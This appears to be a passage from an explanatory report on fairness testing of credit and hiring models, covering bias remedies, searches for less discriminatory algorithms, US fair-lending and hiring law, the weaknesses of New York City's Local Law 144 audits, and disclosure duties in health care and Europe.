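If the lender earns $1,000 on each good loan and loses $2,000 on each default, closing the gap adds $50,000 to its earnings. If each default costs $4,000, closing the gap reduces earnings by $50,000, or $333 for each additional creditworthy borrower. That is about 2.6% of the $1.91 million that the original model earns on these 10,000 applicants. Overall accuracy rises from 84.8% to 85.8% in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the cost of closing the gap.

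The lender can meet its 5-point limit without closing the whole gap. If the scores rank applicants well, the rejected applicants nearest the cut-off are the most likely to repay, so approving the first 100 additional repayers should add no more than about 33 defaults.

The same remedy is much more expensive when the inputs are weak. If approving 90% of group B's repayers means approving 40% of its non-repayers, the lender makes 150 more good loans and 250 more bad ones. It would break even only if a default cost 60% of what a good loan earns, which is unlikely when a default can mean losing most of the money lent. Many of the 250 borrowers would also have debts they couldn't pay. The lender should therefore look for better inputs before it changes the cut-off.

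### Searching for an equally accurate model

Because training involves randomness, a team can sometimes reduce a gap by training many models and choosing an accurate one with a smaller gap. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, using three common types of model and public data about income, employment and mortgages. For every combination of data and model type, they trained 5,000 models on each of 45 samples. The highest and lowest gaps in selection rates were often about 20% apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

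The search needs a stopping point, since the next model could always be better. Hays and colleagues stop when

value of reducing the gap × expected reduction from one more model ≤ cost of training it

The expected reduction is unknown, but a rough upper limit is easy to calculate. After 60 models, the 61st has a 1-in-61 chance of being the best so far. If the smallest gap found is 12 points, the new model can reduce it by at most 12 points, so the expected reduction is no more than about 0.2 points. Hays and colleagues use a more careful limit that holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%, so that a firm can show a court or its own compliance team that it searched long enough. In their experiments, gains after about 60 models fell to hundredths of a percent per model. Computing cost an estimated $165 for about 4 million small models.

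A lender should expect less improvement than these figures suggest. Each sample had only 3,000 people, whereas a credit model may be trained on millions of records, and Hays and colleagues expect larger datasets to produce less variation. The 20% spread is between the two most extreme of thousands of models, and the model with the smallest gap may have a larger one on new data.

### How well the remedies work

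*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, tested eight remedies on 32 prediction tasks and repeated every experiment 20 times. The tasks covered income, credit, reoffending, bank marketing and health care, and each involved one protected attribute. The table gives average results for four of the remedies.

| Remedy | True-positive rate, better-off group | True-positive rate, worse-off group | False-positive rate, worse-off group |
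|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 60.5% | 22.9% |
| Reweighting | 64.6% | 66.1% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial training | 65.4% | 64.9% | 23.5% |
| Adjusting outputs for equalised odds | 66.0% | 63.1% | 28.7% |
| Rebalancing the data and removing suspect labels | 66.9% | 68.7% | 27.9% |

All four nearly eliminate the 10-point difference between the averages, and two of them slightly reverse it. But an average can hide gaps in opposite directions on different tasks, so a team should not expect the same result on its own data. The worse-off group also received more undeserved favourable decisions, which in lending means more defaults.

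Evidence on how these remedies affect accuracy is mixed. In *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, Biswas and Rajan (2020) applied seven remedies to 40 highly rated models from Kaggle, a data science competition site. Changing the data preserved performance, but changing the outputs often reduced it considerably. Newer methods that adjust cut-offs may do better because they search for the values that preserve the most accuracy. Delaney and colleagues compared one such method of their own with a training constraint from Fairlearn.

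| Model | Remedy | Gap when fitted | Gap on new data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, income | Training constraint | 0 | 8.8 points | 81% |
| | Adjusted cut-offs | 2.0 points | 1.1 points | 81% |
| Random forest, income | Training constraint | 0 | 7.5 points | 86% |
| | Adjusted cut-offs | 1.6 points | 3.3 points | 86% |
| Boosted trees, heart attacks | Training constraint | 0 | 11.8 points | 89% |
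| | Adjusted cut-offs | 0.6 points | 2.9 points | 87% |

The gaps are in true-positive rates. The constraint did not carry over to new data because all three models had memorised their training data. The comparison favours the toolkit's own developers, and a constraint could hold up better on a simpler model. Still, the smaller gaps came with an accuracy loss of at most 2 points, and the results are a strong reason to judge any remedy only on new data.

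### Making the better-served group worse off

The lender could also pass its test by harming group A. If it refused 720 more of group A's creditworthy applicants, both groups would have a true-positive rate of 75% and nobody in group B would gain a loan. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that researchers have adopted strict equality as their default goal and so cause avoidable harm to everyone involved. Earlier experiments that Chen and colleagues cite found this pattern, called levelling down, in image and language tasks, and some methods made results worse for every group.

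Levelling down is not inevitable. Across the 256 combinations of remedy and task that Chen and colleagues tested, the worse-off group's true-positive rate rose significantly in 55% and fell in 4%. The better-off group's rate fell in 51%, so the gains often came at its expense. Chen and colleagues call this zero-sum, which is a little too strong. Rebalancing the data, for example, raised one group's average rate by 8 points and lowered the other's by less than 4.

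An egalitarian can also reply that making everyone equally badly off is better in one respect, equality, but worse overall. The philosopher Campbell Brown has suggested that critics must explain what "better in a respect" means before their objection can succeed. These arguments may defend equality as a value, but they give the lender no reason to refuse 720 good borrowers.

Requiring a minimum rate for every group, instead of limiting the gap between groups, avoids the problem, and Delaney and colleagues show how to do this. If the lender required a true-positive rate of at least 85% in each group, refusing more applicants from group A could not help it meet the requirement. Chen and colleagues also tried applying one remedy only to the worse-off group, which improved that group's results without reducing the other's and kept overall accuracy similar. But this treats people differently by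 group when decisions are made, which raises a legal problem.

### Where the law restricts different cut-offs

US law forbids group-specific cut-offs in many cases where they would be most useful. In hiring, the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* bans employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer should assume this covers scores from a CV-screening model.

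In lending, the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars creditors from considering a protected attribute in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, with limited exceptions. A lender may favour applicants aged 62 or older, so it could use a lower cut-off if group B consisted of them, but not if group B were women or a racial group. Guessing the group from a surname and address is unlikely to avoid this restriction. The rule also covers neutral criteria that a lender uses as stand-ins for a protected attribute with intent to advantage or disadvantage people.

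Special-purpose credit programmes, which extend credit to groups that need it, used to give lenders another way to address a disparity. An April 2026 rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026).

The lender can still lower the cut-off for everyone, but this may cost far more. Suppose it approves the same 200 additional people in group B, plus 192 more repayers and 320 more non-repayers in group A. The gap falls to 4 points, but the lender breaks even only if a default costs about 0.9 times what a good loan earns. Improving the inputs or choosing a fairer model is usually more promising. Both use group labels to build or select the model, but not to decide on individual applications. Because the credit rule mentions an intention to advantage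 people, the lender should get legal advice before choosing inputs specifically to help group B.

The law also affects whether a firm has to look for a fairer model. Under disparate impact doctrine, a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that a claimant can defeat a firm's business justification by identifying an alternative that serves the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) adds that if a firm finds a fairer model and rejects it, that model might be used as evidence against the firm. This could discourage firms from searching, but a firm that never searches risks having a claimant find a fairer model first.

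This pressure has weakened in lending. The April rule states that the federal credit discrimination law does not recognise disparate-impact liability, and *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims. The rule may not last. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced on 29 October that the National Urban League and an association of community developers had sued over the rule. In hiring, the statute still prohibits employers from refusing a less discriminatory alternative that a claimant has demonstrated.

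### Retesting and deciding whether to release

After applying a remedy, the lender should run the whole test again, including the groups and measures that already passed. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing bias on one protected attribute increased it on another. The repaired model then goes through the release gate like any other candidate, and the person who grants exceptions decides any case still over the limit.

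Sometimes the right decision is not to deploy. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) investigates the city's attempt, over several years, to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud, called Smart Check. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the reporting, the city found bias in testing and revised the model. When it tried the revised model on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

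Amsterdam's repair worked on the test data but not on the people who applied. A lender can guard against this by running a repaired model alongside its existing process for a few months without acting on the model's decisions. A few months is too short to learn who repays, but the lender could see whether the groups' selection rates match those in the test before the model's decisions affect any applicants.

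## Whether legal requirements lead to more testing

Practitioners often told interviewers that their teams would test for fairness if somebody required it. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers have since published a few audits that they probably would not have published otherwise, but the required calculation can miss large racial disparities in particular jobs.

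### What the New York audit computes

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law places these duties on the employer, although most employers rent the software from a vendor. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

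The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

In the earlier name-swap test, where the interview rates were 42% and 38%, group B's impact ratio would be 0.90. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The four-fifths rule uses the same kind of ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to fix a tool whose ratio is low.

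The median can be a poor substitute for the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and 520 from group A and 480 from group B score above the median. Group B's impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, 130 from group A and 70 from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

The audit also does not account for whether applicants are qualified, so it cannot reveal a gap in true-positive rates. It does not cover age or disability either. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the law's tests as a minimum set. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

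### How many employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits the way a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. The researchers confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could differ elsewhere in the job market.

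This does not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet these conditions, and outsiders cannot check. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, an employer can avoid the law's requirements by making sure that human managers play the main role in decisions. An employer that posts nothing might therefore be breaking the law, leaving the main role to people, or using no such tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

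Some employers stopped using the tools instead of auditing them. One told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used its systems for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports others doing the same. Applicants do not necessarily benefit, because human recruiters can also be biased and no law requires auditing them.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that relied on a published audit could cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Their accounts are better evidence that companies fear creating a record than the interviews with development teams are, although these clients withheld the results instead of skipping the test.

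### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

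Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 out of 386 (2.3%), while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. Much of the difference probably arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. The 13 distinct reports in Wright and colleagues' study had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are spread randomly across reports, about half of all reports that long will contain at least one.

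Missing data make the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women could be from 27% (40/150) to 60% (90/150), depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and its ratio to the men's rate could be from 0.53 to 1.2. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

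A few audits did not involve real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case the auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats people.

### Enforcement before and after 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has mostly waited for complaints, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that it received two in two years. Other complaints may not have reached it. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found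 one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and the department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations. It now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list the automated hiring tools they use.

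So far these are plans and predictions. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. A rise in published audits, or fines for employers without one, would be better evidence that the new approach works.

### How a tool can pass overall and fail job by job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Stanford researchers, found a more basic weakness in how auditors add up results. It used records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

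Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above 0.8. The researchers then calculated the ratios for each position and flagged those where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

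| | Positions with enough data | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 10.6% |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 0.8% |
| White applicants | 877 | 0.5% |

About 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to positions flagged for their group. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the flagged positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. The software disadvantaged Black applicants in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions.

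Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the averaging with a warehouse job and a finance job. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Recommended | Group A | Group B | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 240 of 400 (60%) | 420 of 600 (70%) | 0.86 |
| Finance job | 300 of 600 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.00 |

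The combined figures look equal, but the software recommends group B's finance applicants only 60% as often as group A's. This kind of cancelling out probably explains only part of the pattern in the pymetrics data, since the software disadvantaged white applicants in very few positions. Dilution probably matters more, because most positions were not flagged for any group and these raise the average.

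New York's rules let an auditor pool records from many employers that use the same tool, and the city's example appears to merge different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating the ratio separately for each position, the approach US employment guidelines already take to hiring by people.

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reasonably presents the study as a warning about the audits most employers rely on, but the data end before New York's audits began. The software had passed an earlier pooled analysis by pymetrics' own researchers, so the study cannot show how many Local Law 144 audits miss a similar problem. It also covers only one vendor, and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. The researchers could not tell which applicants would have done the job well, and they do not yet know what causes the bias (Stanford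 University, 2026). A flagged position should be investigated, but the flag does not prove illegal discrimination.

An audit of one employer's tool would also miss harm that builds up across employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than expected if the decisions were independent.

### Bank supervision and the federal retreat

US lending has had anti-discrimination rules since the 1970s. Bank examiners can inspect a lender's records and models, so they do not have to rely on what it chooses to publish. Many mortgage lenders must also report each applicant's race and the outcome of the application. This oversight may explain the compliance teams that Andrus and colleagues heard about at some financial institutions, but their interviews do not show how common such teams are or how far supervision accounts for them.

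Credit regulation also gives lenders some legal protection for testing. If a lender voluntarily tests its own compliance and corrects the likely violations it finds, the results are generally privileged, which limits their use in court. But the privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people to a branch to pose as applicants. It does not cover analysis of existing loan files, so the loan table in this example would not qualify.

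Since 2025, the federal government has removed much of the pressure to look for disparate impact. Bommasani and colleagues point to Executive Order 14281 of 2025, which directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. The credit rule of April 2026 and the moves against the Uniform Guidelines reduced the pressure further. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) also reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts the main law on job discrimination.

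An executive order cannot repeal that law, so job applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who says he was passed over for more than 100 jobs is suing Workday, whose software screened the applications. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do.

The federal retreat could affect testing in opposite ways. Banks have less reason to pay for tests that no examiner will ask about, but New York employers may be more willing to publish an audit with poor results if federal officials are unlikely to act on it. Both effects are guesses. If banks do test less over the next few years, that would be better evidence that supervision works than anything available now.

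### Disclosure rules in health care

Federal health-care rules rely more on disclosure than on testing. The HTI-1 rule requires developers of certified health-record software to give hospitals information about the predictive models they supply, including how they assessed fairness. Since May 2025, a separate anti-discrimination rule has required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Neither rule sets a limit on disparities or requires hospitals to publish results.

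The rise in bias evaluations between the 2023 and 2024 hospital surveys is hard to credit to HTI-1, because software developers had until the start of 2025 to comply and the rule does not require hospitals to test anything. Some hospitals may have started early because they expected more regulation. Others may have had more staff or more experience with the models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reviewed 22 studies and still found failures to analyse bias by group, along with large differences in hospitals' capacity to oversee AI. In December 2025, the federal health IT office proposed dropping HTI-1's disclosure requirements for predictive models.

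### Postponed duties in Europe and Colorado

The EU AI Act places most of its testing duties on companies that develop high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. A developer must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. It must also keep technical documentation that includes signed test reports and the metrics it used to assess potentially discriminatory impacts. Public bodies, lenders and some other users must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

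The EU AI Act does not name a fairness measure or a maximum gap, and developers of hiring and credit systems normally check their own compliance. Regulators can demand the documentation, but developers do not have to publish their results by group. The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the requirements for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which is also the date for credit scoring. It is therefore too early to know whether the requirements lead to more testing.

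Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to document how they had evaluated them for discrimination. Organisations using the systems had to complete an impact assessment every year, though many with fewer than 50 employees were exempt. The legislature later delayed the start from February to June 2026 and continued to reconsider the duties, so the requirements in the 2024 text may no longer be current.

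### Budgets, minimal audits and small firms

Supporters of legal duties argue that a requirement leads organisations to make someone responsible for fairness testing and to fund it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) asserts that only concrete mechanisms such as procurement rules and sector-specific safeguards will rebuild public trust in AI. The evidence from New York gives some support to the argument about responsibility and funding, since at least 11 firms carried out the published audits and somebody at each audited organisation had to commission and pay for them. But both counts of published audits began after the law took effect, so they cannot show how many audits would have happened without it.

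The evidence is stronger for the objection that narrow duties produce minimal audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the groups the law lists. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that an audit can also approve an unfair policy if it starts after the organisation has chosen what the system should predict. Its example is the health-care program that predicted costs. A broader duty would not necessarily be better, though, because a company that can choose its own measure may choose one it expects to pass.

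Compliance also costs small firms more per applicant. If an audit cost a hypothetical $20,000, an employer with 10,000 applicants a year would pay $2 per applicant, and one with 100 would pay $200. The studies of Local Law 144 counted audits but did not measure their costs, so claims about the actual burden remain unsupported.

Employers can share the cost by pooling data through the vendor, which also gives small employers a larger sample. It would be better for the vendor to pool applicants across employers only within each type of job, and to publish a separate result for each type, because pooling all jobs together hid the disparities in the pymetrics data.

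A larger employer can have its auditor calculate the ratio for each job, at the cut-off the employer actually uses, without waiting for the rules to change. This takes very little extra work if the auditor already has the applicants' groups, jobs and scores.
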